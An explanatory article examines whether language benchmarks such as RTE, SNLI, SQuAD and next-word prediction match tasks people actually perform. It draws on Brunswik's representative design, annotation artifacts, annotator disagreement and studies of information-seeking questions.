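# Ecological validity of language benchmarks: entailment, question answering, word analogies and next-word prediction compared with tasks people perform

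## What is ecological validity, and what is the argument against these benchmarks?

Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's tasks, materials and conditions match those in which people ordinarily use the ability being tested, so that the results hold there too. Psychologists developed the idea in disputes about laboratory experiments. Critics have since applied it to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare computer systems. Researchers have long used entailment, question answering, word analogies and next-word prediction to measure language understanding in machines. Critics object that people seldom perform these tasks in ordinary life. If so, a high score may be weak evidence of how well a machine handles language in ordinary use.

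Invented items show the form of each:

- *Textual entailment.* Text: "Maria sold her bicycle to a neighbour in May." Hypothesis: "A neighbour bought Maria's bicycle." Would a reader of the text take the hypothesis to be true? A well-known collection of such items is RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), and researchers also call the task natural language inference.
- *Reading comprehension.* Passage: "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work." Question: "When did the bridge open?" The best-known collection is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset.
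- *Word analogy.* "Man is to king as woman is to what?"
- *Next-word prediction.* "She put the kettle on and made a cup of ..." The system gives a probability to every word that might follow. Its surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did follow, and its perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so lower is better.

### Four tests in one paper

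All four appear in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model on more than two dozen datasets without retraining it for any of them. In the "few-shot" condition, they put some solved examples, usually between 10 and 100, in the text that the model had to continue, and in the "zero-shot" condition they gave none.

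| Test | GPT-3 in 2020 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, Penn Treebank (perplexity, zero-shot) | 20.5 | 35.8, the previous zero-shot best |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, few-shot) | 69.8 | 93.0, the best system trained for the task |
| RTE (accuracy, few-shot) | 69.0% | 92.5%, the best system trained for the task |
| Analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam (accuracy, few-shot) | 65.2% | 57%, the average applicant; 20%, guessing |

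The scores are history now, and even then specialised systems did far better on two of the tests. What matters here is the use to which Brown and colleagues put them. They treated each as a sign of some ability, and they took the steady fall in prediction error as the models grew, together with the rise in the other scores, as evidence of broad progress on language tasks. (Their analogies were multiple-choice questions with five word pairs to choose from, a different format from the king-and-woman item above.)

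"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, does consider how its tests resemble human conditions, but mostly in how a person learns what the task is. It compares a single worked example to the instructions given to crowdworkers, people whom researchers pay by the item, usually online, to write or label test material. It includes SAT analogies partly because such questions are unusual in ordinary text, which a critic who cares about ecological validity would count against the test.

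### Brunswik: cues and situations

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a much narrower meaning. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, explain his usage with the example of guessing a stranger's age. The observer cannot see age directly and has to rely on cues such as hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with true age. The correlation between a cue and the observer's guess is separate, since people can rely heavily on a poor cue or ignore a good one.

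In this sense, ecological validity is a property of cues, not of experiments, but an experiment can distort the validity of the cues inside it. Brunswik complained about rat experiments in which food was always on the right, so that direction predicted food perfectly. Few cues are that reliable outside the laboratory. The same thing can happen to words in a benchmark. If every false hypothesis in an entailment collection contained "not", that word would reveal the answer there but be a poor guide elsewhere.

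Critics of benchmarks usually mean something closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design, which holds that an experimenter should sample situations as carefully as subjects. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) accused his colleagues of a double standard. Two studies of whether people can judge intelligence from a photograph used 63 and 274 judges, but only 12 faces each. At the extreme, a psychologist had cited a newspaper story in which a crowd failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal, so only two people were being judged. Such studies could support a claim about judges in general, but hardly any claim about faces in general.

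His remedy was to calculate the uncertainty from sampling both people and situations. In one study, 25 judges rated 46 photographs, and he examined the halo effect, the tendency of a rating on one trait to influence the rating on another. On two closely related versions of the correlation, the standard error was .09 for a new sample of photographs and .04 for a new sample of judges. He suspected that this was the usual pattern, because people are probably more alike than situations are. In another study he took the situations from daily life, stopping a university student during her day and having her estimate the sizes of things around her.

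In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998), who had been Brunswik's student, reduces the principle to the rule that researchers should generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. A reading-comprehension benchmark may contain tens of thousands of questions, but if crowdworkers wrote all of them under the same instructions, each with a paragraph in view, the benchmark samples one situation thoroughly and no others. Adding more questions of the same sort will make the score more precise, but it won't justify generalising the score to other situations.

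### From cues to resemblance

By the 1970s psychologists were using "ecological validity" to mean something like closeness to everyday life. Hammond could not say who had started this usage, and thought it a corruption that confused the validity of cues with representative design. It is most often associated with the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser. In a 1976 book he wrote that the concept is a reminder to psychologists that an experiment's artificial situation may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways, and that its results may then be irrelevant to what they want to explain. Two years later, in an address on memory research, he made the same criticism of experiments with word lists and digits, which started a dispute with defenders of laboratory research that lasted into the 1990s.

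Urie Bronfenbrenner, a developmental psychologist, often gets credit for the everyday-life sense too, but he argued against it. In *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development*, Bronfenbrenner (1977) described it as already current and rejected it as too simple and scientifically unsound, because it judged a study's validity by its location, whatever the question. He proposed instead that a study is ecologically valid to the extent that its subjects experience the environment as having the properties the investigator supposes it to have. A laboratory is better than the family home for studying how a small child behaves with its mother in a strange place, because the laboratory is strange to the child. But it misleads about how the two usually behave. In one set of studies, infants smiled at and reached for their fathers more than their mothers at home, but favoured their mothers in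 the laboratory. On his account, a researcher who wants to treat laboratory behaviour as representative of behaviour elsewhere must show an empirical relation between them.

This last demand points to a division within the modern concept. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, split it into representativeness (the task and materials resemble those of everyday life) and generalisability (the findings hold there), and they give more weight to generalisability. Their examples show how a finding can generalise even when the task is unrepresentative. In 1897 Adolf Jost found that people remembered nonsense syllables about three times as well when 24 repetitions were spread over twelve days instead of three. Lists of nonsense syllables resemble nothing in daily life, but spaced practice also helped postal workers learning to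 type postcodes. Kvavilashvili and Ellis consider a laboratory finding that generalises this well ecologically valid, even if its materials were unlike those of everyday life.

Because the term has so many senses, it is easy to misuse. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers use it to dismiss experiments without saying what an experiment should resemble. They cite an 1899 dispute in which Wesley Mills objected that cats shut in Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not act naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situation unnatural without naming anything in it that was unfit. They advise researchers to stop talking about the "real world" and name the setting they mean, such as attention while baking a cake with a partner or attention in a waiting room. This advice applies at least as well to language,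 because "real language use" includes reading a lease, calming a child, haggling and following a lecture, and a test could closely resemble one of these but hardly resemble the rest.

### Neighbouring kinds of validity

Several other properties of a test go by similar names, and a complaint about one can easily pass for a complaint about another.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The entailment collection with the telltale "not" lacks it, because a system could score well by spotting that one word. Measures taken from everyday use can lack it too. For example, a count of how often customers thank a chatbot may measure how polite the customers are rather than how well the chatbot performs.

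*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) applies the term *ecological validity* to language benchmarks and treats it as the special case in which findings carry over to naturally occurring situations. If a system answers questions about encyclopedia paragraphs well and does equally well on news articles, the result has some external validity. It may still lack ecological validity, because both sets of questions may be of a kind that nobody asks outside a test.

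*Face validity* concerns only whether a test looks, at a glance, like a test of the ability. Reading-comprehension questions have high face validity because they look like school exercises. Next-word prediction has little, and readers new to the field often wonder what it has to do with understanding.

*Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same ability. Two entailment collections built by different people in different ways converge if the same systems do best on both. This is some evidence that they measure the intended ability, although two collections with the same flaw will also converge.

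### The argument, step by step

In its short form, the argument starts from the premise that people rarely perform these tasks, applies a rule about sampling, and draws a conclusion about understanding. The conclusion follows only with two further premises, (3) and (4) below.

1. People seldom judge whether one isolated sentence follows from another, answer questions from someone who is looking at the answer, complete word analogies, or guess the next word of a text. (Empirical)
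2. A test of an ability should sample the situations in which people use that ability. (Measurement)
3. Where a test does not sample those situations, its scores support conclusions about them only if separate evidence connects the two. (Measurement)
4. For these four kinds of test, such evidence is missing or weak. (Empirical)
5. Therefore high scores on these tests do not establish that a system understands language.

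The conclusion does not follow without (3) and (4), because an unrepresentative test can still yield results that hold elsewhere, as the nonsense syllables show. The argument therefore depends largely on whether benchmark scores carry over to the tasks people perform, which has to be measured because inspecting the test items cannot settle it.

The claim in (1) combines four claims, and some may be true while others are false. Its verb is also a weak point, because it is unclear what counts as doing a task. People at dinner don't state a hypothesis and ask for a verdict on it, but a guest who hears that the last train leaves at eleven and starts looking for her coat at half past ten has drawn a conclusion from what someone said. It is debatable whether she has done the entailment task or something that only overlaps with it.

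Statement (2) is Brunswik's principle, and it is strongest when the claim being tested covers a whole range of situations, as "this system understands language" does. Bronfenbrenner's point qualifies it, because an artificial setting may be the right one for a narrower question, such as whether a system can handle negation at all.

The conclusion leaves open whether the systems understand language, and it applies to low scores as much as to high ones. Brown and colleagues found GPT-3 weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences, including RTE. If the artificiality of the task is a reason to discount high RTE scores, it is also a reason to discount GPT-3's weak result.

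### Whose tasks?

"Tasks people perform" can mean what people do with language among themselves, such as gossip, promise, explain, console or give directions. It can also mean what people want a machine to do for them, such as summarise a report, draft a letter or find a clause in a contract. These two sets of tasks only partly overlap. For example, few people want a machine to keep a promise for them, and people would rarely ask a friend to check ten thousand invoices for a misspelt name.

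A benchmark may therefore be more ecologically valid under one reading than the other. It would be odd to ask someone in conversation to judge whether a sentence follows from a document, but reasonable to ask this of software that checks a summary against its source. De Vries and colleagues are concerned with the machine's users, and would begin by finding a group of people who need help with some task. Someone who doubts that a machine understands language as people do is concerned with conversation, reading and persuasion. A benchmark made entirely of office tasks would not answer that doubt, however closely it matched real office work.

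## Do people ever judge whether one sentence entails another?

Researchers took the entailment task from software and did not suppose that people perform it in everyday life. Search engines, question-answering systems and news summarisers all have to recognise when two differently worded passages mean the same thing, or when one includes the information in the other. In the early 2000s researchers worked on this problem separately for each application. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, proposed a single shared task so that researchers could compare their methods. Their 2005 competition, often called RTE-1, received 17 submissions.

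Each item pairs a text, T, with a hypothesis, H. In the PASCAL research network's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), T entails H if readers can infer the meaning of H from that of T, "as would typically be interpreted by people". Under the 2006 revision, which later work usually quotes, T entails H if a reader of T would normally conclude that H is very probably true.

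### A task taken from applications

Annotators collected the pairs in seven settings, five of which reproduced a step in some piece of software:

| Application | How annotators made the pair | Example | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Entered a statement from the news into a search engine and chose a text from the results | T: Google files for its stock-market listing. H: Google goes public. | Yes |
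| Question answering | Turned a question and its proposed answer into a statement | T: Norway's most famous painting, "The Scream" by Edvard Munch, is back. H: Munch painted "The Scream". | Yes |
| Information extraction (filling a database from text) | Stated a relation that a news sentence might express | T: Regan attended a ceremony in Washington to commemorate the Normandy landings. H: Washington is in Normandy. | No |
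| Machine translation | Compared an automatic translation with a human one | T: The economy created 228,000 jobs after a disappointing 112,000 in June. H: It created 228,000 after disappointing the 112,000 of June. | No |
| Paraphrasing | Applied a rewriting rule that a program had found | T: The girl was found in Drummondville. H: Drummondville contains the girl. | No |

For the other two settings, annotators compared news reports of the same event and wrote exercises like those in high school, where pupils judge whether a statement follows from a story. So RTE-1 included one task that people perform, though mainly at school.

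The annotators then replaced pronouns with names, shortened many hypotheses and kept true and false pairs equal in number. A second judge, who saw only the pair, agreed with the first on about 80% of items. With an even split, two people answering at random would agree half the time, so agreement beyond chance (the statistic kappa) was (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is moderate. The organisers discarded the disputed pairs and a further 13% that looked controversial, together about a third of the total, which left 1,367 pairs.

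Dagan and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not directly predict performance within a particular application, because the benchmark's mix of items did not match that of any application. The even split between true and false pairs alone makes a large difference. Suppose a system judges 90% of true pairs and 90% of false pairs correctly, and so scores 90% on the benchmark. If a search engine gives it 1,000 passages, of which only 10 support the query, it will accept 9 of those 10 and wrongly accept 99 of the other 990.

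Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues (2003) had already defended the task on other grounds in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*. They called detecting entailment and contradiction a "minimal, necessary criterion" of understanding, because anyone who can't see that "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing" conflict has failed to understand them. They did not think it sufficient, because a person who understands a text can also relate it to the world, for instance by knowing what its instructions require. They also warned against testing a mere symptom of understanding, which could be produced without understanding, just as bleaching measles spots would clear them without curing the disease.

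On the view that the ability to judge entailment comes with understanding a language, it does not matter much how often people are asked to do it. Failing an entailment test would also be more informative than passing one, provided that the failure comes from the language and not from an unfamiliar format. The view includes an argument against testing systems only on useful tasks. A dialogue system may respond correctly because it has a good model of its task, even if it handles the wording badly, whereas an entailment test is not tied to a particular task.

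### What should count as following?

In formal semantics, a text entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the text is true. RTE-1's organisers used a looser standard and accepted some hypotheses that were not certain given the text. One text describes Yemen as an Arab and Islamic state, and they accepted the hypothesis that Yemen's national language is Arabic. In another, the government claims that two out of three Americans are fat, and they accepted the hypothesis that two out of three are.

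Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) recounts a dispute over how to define entailment for annotators. In 2005, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued for a more precise definition that would limit the world knowledge annotators may use and separate what a sentence entails from what it only suggests. For example, "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, but it would still be true if nobody had. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should come naturally to untrained annotators, and that the field should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including those a sentence only suggests.

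This was partly a dispute about ecological validity. With a precise definition, researchers would know exactly which ability they were testing, but few readers sort their conclusions into semanticists' categories. No formal agreement followed. The large collections of the next decade were closer to Manning's position in using intuitive judgements from untrained people, but they largely dropped the practical settings he had also favoured.

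The wording of the looser definition also admits inferences that are not entailments. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018) that someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that she is reading something, which the sentence does not entail. They propose that T entails H if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what H asserts from what T asserts. Their definition depends on whether the inference is justified, not on whether readers would make it, so a mistaken inference does not count as an entailment even if most people make it.

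### Sentences written to order

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (2015), replaced the applications with a writing exercise. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which concerns training language models on ambiguous labels, describes the procedure. With an invented caption it goes like this:

1. A crowdworker reads the caption of a photograph: "A man in a helmet rides a bicycle down a hill."
2. The worker writes a sentence that is definitely true given the caption: "A man is outdoors." The pair gets the label *entailment*.
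3. The worker writes one that might be true: "A man is racing his brother." This is *neutral*.
4. The worker writes one that is definitely false: "A man is asleep." This is *contradiction*.

MultiNLI (2018) kept SNLI's procedure but drew on a wider range of texts, including letters, fiction and telephone conversations. The method is cheap, and it gave researchers hundreds of thousands of pairs, enough to train neural networks. But people wrote SNLI's hypotheses only because the instructions asked for three per caption, whereas most of RTE-1's came from something outside the test, such as a question or a translation. The captions are ordinary descriptions, but hardly anyone outside a study makes up a false statement about a caption and asks whether it follows.

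Workers who write thousands of sentences to order fall into habits. It is quickest to write a true sentence by being vaguer than the caption, and a false one by denying something or describing the person doing something incompatible. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how well these habits predict the label. They trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses, without the sentences the hypotheses were supposed to follow from. It still chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label would be right about a third of the time. Words such as "outdoors" were typical of entailed hypotheses, while "nobody" and "sleeping" were typical of contradictory ones.

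Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten collections in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). A classifier that saw only the hypothesis did clearly better on several of them than always guessing the most common label would, and it reached about 69% accuracy on SNLI. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews another experiment, in which researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on pairs containing meaningless sentences and then tested it on meaningful ones. The results suggested that BERT had relied mainly on surface patterns.

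This is a failure of construct validity, caused by the artificial situation in which workers wrote the sentences. "Sleeping" is a cue that works only inside the study, like direction in the rat experiments Brunswik complained about. A system can score 67% on SNLI without reading the caption, so only the part of a score above that level is clear evidence of inference, though this doesn't prove that any particular system ignored the caption. Datasets built by other methods also contain giveaways. In RTE-1, pairs that shared nearly all their words were more often false than true, and some entrants took this into account when designing their systems. HANS, a later collection, tests whether systems rely on shared words.

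### Where readers disagree

The single correct label is artificial too. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five collections, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. The workers moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then removed unreliable workers and a few unusable pairs, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

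If people disagreed only through carelessness, their judgements on a pair of sentences would scatter around one value. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two models to most of the judgements on each pair, one with a single peak and one that could have several, and compared how well they predicted ten judgements that had been held back. Most pairs had one peak, but about 20% had a substantial second one, which means a sizeable group of readers had consistently drawn a different conclusion. On one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

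The new majority judgement matched the published label on only 79% of the SNLI pairs, 71% of the MultiNLI pairs and 69% of the RTE pairs. Some of the mismatch probably comes from dividing a continuous slider into three equal parts, but a system marked wrong on such items may simply be giving the answer that a different group of readers would give.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that readers disagreed more when they had more context, even though context left them less to imagine about the situation. They made new pairs from Wikipedia sentences and showed them as single words, as sentences or with a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They suggest that people with little context fall back on the same conventional readings, while a paragraph gives them more to interpret in their own ways. They treat the result as preliminary,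 partly because longer texts are more tiring to judge. However, tiredness alone should not produce separate peaks in the ratings, and their measure of separate peaks was also higher for sentences and paragraphs than for words, though it did not differ between the two. People outside a test usually have the context, so isolated sentences may make readers look more unanimous than they are in ordinary reading.

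For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgements on each of more than 4,500 items, a dataset they called ChaosNLI. The items they took from SNLI and MultiNLI were only those on which three of the original five annotators had agreed, so the dataset overstates how much people disagree in general. The most common label among the 100 judgements often differed from the original majority label.

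Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, think that much of this is a clash between asking whether a sentence follows logically and asking whether it follows by common sense. A logician will say that "The woman is cutting a tomato" does not entail that she is slicing it, since she may be cutting it into squares, but most people would probably accept the inference. They propose that annotators record the logical verdict separately from the range of common-sense ones, which would keep both things that Zaenen and Manning wanted.

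People's beliefs also affect how they judge entailment. In *Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models problems with the same logical form but different content, which agreed with common belief, conflicted with it or used nonsense words. Both people and models reasoned more accurately when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. The effect was plain in syllogisms (arguments from two premises to a conclusion) and slight in the simplest inference items, the ones closest to NLI. A benchmark that defines entailment by what readers would infer will count some of this influence as correct. Relying on belief is often reasonable in ordinary life, since a surprising conclusion is good reason to doubt the premises, but someone checking whether a document supports a claim has to set aside what they already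 believe about it.

### People who check one text against another

Some people do this as part of their job. Condoravdi and colleagues were working on a database in which engineers shared tips for repairing printers and photocopiers. Over the years it filled with duplicates and contradictions, which human validators had to find. A validator might have to notice that "Corrosion caused intermittent electrical contact" and "Corrosion prevented continuous electrical contact" could describe the same fault. This is nearly the entailment task, except that validators have to find the two sentences themselves.

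Fact-checkers compare a claim with its source, and an editor may check whether a report supports each sentence of its summary. A lawyer reading a contract wants to know whether it permits, forbids or never mentions something. In all these cases the person is checking a definite statement against a text, so the explicit hypothesis in RTE, though it looks artificial, is a natural part of the work.

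*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) models the first kind of work. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, producing 185,445 claims in all. Other annotators, who did not know the original sentence, judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or gave too little information. An RTE-1 system was given the relevant sentence or two, but a FEVER system has to find the evidence in Wikipedia before judging the claim, and fact-checkers need that evidence. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right verdict for 51% of claims, but it chose the right verdict and found adequate evidence for only 32%. FEVER's claims were also written for the dataset rather than made in earnest, and altering true claims to produce false ones risks the same giveaways as in SNLI.

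*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) comes closer to what lawyers do when they review contracts. It contains 607 non-disclosure agreements and a fixed list of 17 statements, for example that some obligations survive the end of the agreement. For each statement, a system decides whether the contract entails it, contradicts it or does not mention it, and points to the relevant passages. The texts are whole business documents, where an exception in one clause can reverse what another seems to grant, and the fixed list works like a reviewer's checklist. Some statements will be true of most such agreements, so a system could do fairly well by guessing from the statement alone. Unlike the pattern with "sleeping" in SNLI, this regularity also holds outside the benchmark, and an experienced lawyer also knows what such contracts usually contain.

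The RTE competitions had moved in this direction by 2011. In *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, systems looked for entailment within a collection of documents. In two further tasks, they had to detect whether a statement was new and validate entries for a knowledge base.

In all these jobs people check a conclusion they have been given, whereas in conversation they mostly draw their own. Korman and colleagues call recognising textual entailments a routine part of communication, which is true if drawing a conclusion counts as recognising one. But a guest who hears when the last train leaves has to pick out the conclusion that matters to her, that she should get her coat, from the countless others that follow. An entailment benchmark supplies the hypothesis, so it doesn't test this step. It therefore models contract review fairly well, but following a conversation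 only partly.

### Does the task still tell models apart?

A test can resemble real work and still be so easy that it doesn't distinguish between systems. *LOGicalThought* (2025) concludes from a pilot study with the original hypotheses of ContractNLI and BiomedNLI, a biomedical collection, that standard NLI benchmarks may no longer challenge large models. The researchers then generated harder hypotheses, and the scores of two older NLI classifiers fell from between 63% and 70% on the originals to between 44% and 53%. This shows that the new items are harder for weak systems, but not how well they would distinguish between strong ones.

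Results had been different a year earlier, when *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families and found that all but one of its NLI benchmarks still separated better models from worse ones. The hardest was ANLI, which was written to fool a model and was difficult even for the largest Llama. Those models are now two years old. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* argues that models remain well behind people on inference across many fields of knowledge, but the results it cites are older still. For example, Llama-2 (2023) scored 52 out of 100, far below smaller models trained specially for the task, but that score is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

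*Lost in Inference* also tested a use of NLI that does not require each item to have one right answer. It compared the probability a model gives each of the three labels with the share of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators who chose that label. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was smaller for larger models and fell during training, but it remained substantially larger than the divergence between two groups of people. Accuracy can fail to reveal this difference. For example, if 60 annotators choose "entailment" and 35 choose "neutral", a model that gives "entailment" a probability of 98% is still scored as correct, although its probabilities do not reflect the annotators' disagreement.

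## Are SQuAD's questions like the questions people ask?

People ask and answer questions all day but hardly ever judge entailment, so the criticism of SQuAD is about the kind of question it contains. People usually ask a question because they want to know the answer, whereas the crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions were paid to write them and had the answers in front of them. If their questions differ from other people's as a result, a system could do well on SQuAD and still be of little use to someone with a question of their own.

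### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) wanted *SQuAD* to be a set of questions written by people and large enough to train the models of the time, which needed a lot of data. They picked 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia, ranked by the links between articles, and split them into paragraphs. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The instructions encouraged hard questions in the workers' own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting. The workers wrote 107,785 questions.

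Every answer is therefore a *span*, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. A program can score spans much more easily than free-form answers, but the format excludes a plain "yes" or "no" and any answer that combines text from two places.

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system returns "monsoon trough". Its exact-match score is 0. For F1, the reference has four words once "the" is gone, and the system's answer has two:

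- Precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, is 2/2 = 1.
- Recall, the share of the reference's words that the system returned, is 2/4 = 0.5.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. The monsoon example comes from a real difference between two workers. Rajpurkar and colleagues also had other people answer the test questions and scored one person's answers against the rest. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and these scores are the human baseline, the standard that machines are compared with. The researchers' own fairly simple statistical model reached an F1 of 51.0%.

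### Writing with the answer in view

Researchers call a question *information-seeking* if the person asking does not know the answer and wants it. De Vries and colleagues point out that SQuAD's writers did not need the information, so it is unclear whether their questions resemble those of people who do. Some plainly do not, such as one asking which other motoring club, besides the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". That question hardly makes sense to anyone who has not just read the paragraph. Others make sense without it. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, cites a SQuAD question about which programme at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree, which a college applicant might well ask.

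A writer who has just read a paragraph tends to reuse its words. "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" is answered by a sentence saying that students "thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", and a system can find the answer by matching their words. In *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) measured this overlap by counting the words that a question shares with a 200-character window around its answer, leaving out the 100 most common words. A sample of SQuAD's questions shared 1.52 words on average, compared with 0.38 for English questions from people who had not seen the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 SQuAD questions by hand and found some difference from the passage in wording or grammar in all of them. But names and technical terms, which best identify a passage, are hard to paraphrase.

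The method also guarantees that the paragraph contains an answer, so a system can return the most plausible candidate without deciding whether the question is answerable. In 2018, SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 unanswerable questions (*Question Answering Survey*, 2021). But workers wrote these to be unanswerable, and Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues argue in *Natural Questions* (2019) that a system can recognise such questions with little reasoning.

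Finally, SQuAD gives the system the right paragraph along with the question. Even the simple 2016 model picked the right sentence from it 79.3% of the time, so most of its difficulty was in marking the exact span. People who want to know a fact usually have more trouble finding the right page, and once they have it, they don't much care whether the answer includes words like "movement of".

### What happens when a system has to search

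Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, tested whether these differences matter for building systems. They removed the paragraph, so a system had to find the answer in English Wikipedia, which they had split into 13 million blocks of text, and they compared two ways of searching it.

The first, BM25, is a standard form of keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The second, a learned search, used a neural network to turn the question and each block into a list of 128 numbers, then ranked the blocks by how well their numbers matched the question's. Lee and colleagues first trained the network to pick the passage a given sentence had come from. They usually removed the sentence from the passage, so matching words was often not enough. In both systems, a second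 component then read the top-ranked blocks and extracted an answer.

They ran both on five collections. The figures are percentages of exact matches on the test questions.

| Collection | Did the writer know the answer? | Keyword search | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes, with the passage in view | 33.2 | 20.2 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
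| CuratedTrec (queries to older search engines) | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| WebQuestions (Google's suggested queries) | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |

Keyword search beat learned search on both collections of questions whose writers knew the answers, but lost by 7 to 19 points on the three whose askers did not. In one error, on a question about how many senators each US state has, keyword search found a passage on Georgia's constitution and returned 56, the size of that state's senate. Learned search found the passage with the correct answer, two.

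SQuAD's 13-point gap exaggerates the effect. All its questions come from 536 articles, so a learned search trains repeatedly on the same few articles and does badly on new ones. On development questions, which came from the same articles as the training questions, the gap was only 1.6 points. TriviaQA does not have this problem, and keyword search was only slightly ahead there. The five collections also differ in size and subject, so the asker's knowledge may not explain the whole pattern. Still, a researcher who had compared the two methods on SQuAD alone would have chosen the worse one for people using a search engine. Ranking methods wrongly is a more serious fault in a benchmark than inflating every method's scores, because researchers use benchmarks mainly to choose between methods.

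### Questions from people who did not know

For two collections, Google tried to gather questions from people who did not already know the answers. For Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took anonymised queries that several people had typed into Google's search engine, such as "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode". An annotator received each question with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. If the page held an answer, the annotator marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and where possible a short one inside it.

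Clark and colleagues could not rely on query logs for TyDi QA, which covers 11 languages, including Bengali, Finnish and Kiswahili. They showed people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write questions that they wanted answered and that the snippet did not answer. The snippet was only a prompt, so someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then used Google to find a Wikipedia article for each question.

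| | SQuAD (2016) | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Paid workers reading the paragraph | Google users | Paid annotators prompted by a snippet |
| Text given to the system | One paragraph | A Wikipedia page | A Wikipedia article |
| Questions with no answer marked | Almost none | 51% | 50% in English; from 24% in Arabic to 76% in Kiswahili |
| Answer | A span, as short as possible | Usually a paragraph; also a short answer or yes/no for 36% of questions | A paragraph; where possible also a short answer, ideally one to three words, or yes/no |

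Many of the questions have no answer, for several reasons. In Natural Questions, annotators rejected 14% of the questions as ambiguous, opinion-seeking or otherwise unsuitable, and found no answer on the page for another 37%. In TyDi QA, the share without an answer depends partly on how much Wikipedia contains in each language. Deciding whether to answer makes the task much harder. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored their best early system only on questions with both a long and a short answer, and removed that decision, its F1 rose from about 55 to 68 on long answers and from about 31 to 40 on short ones.

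About 10% of TyDi QA's English questions are yes/no questions, compared with less than 1% of SQuAD's. "What" begins 30% of TyDi QA's English questions and 51% of SQuAD's.

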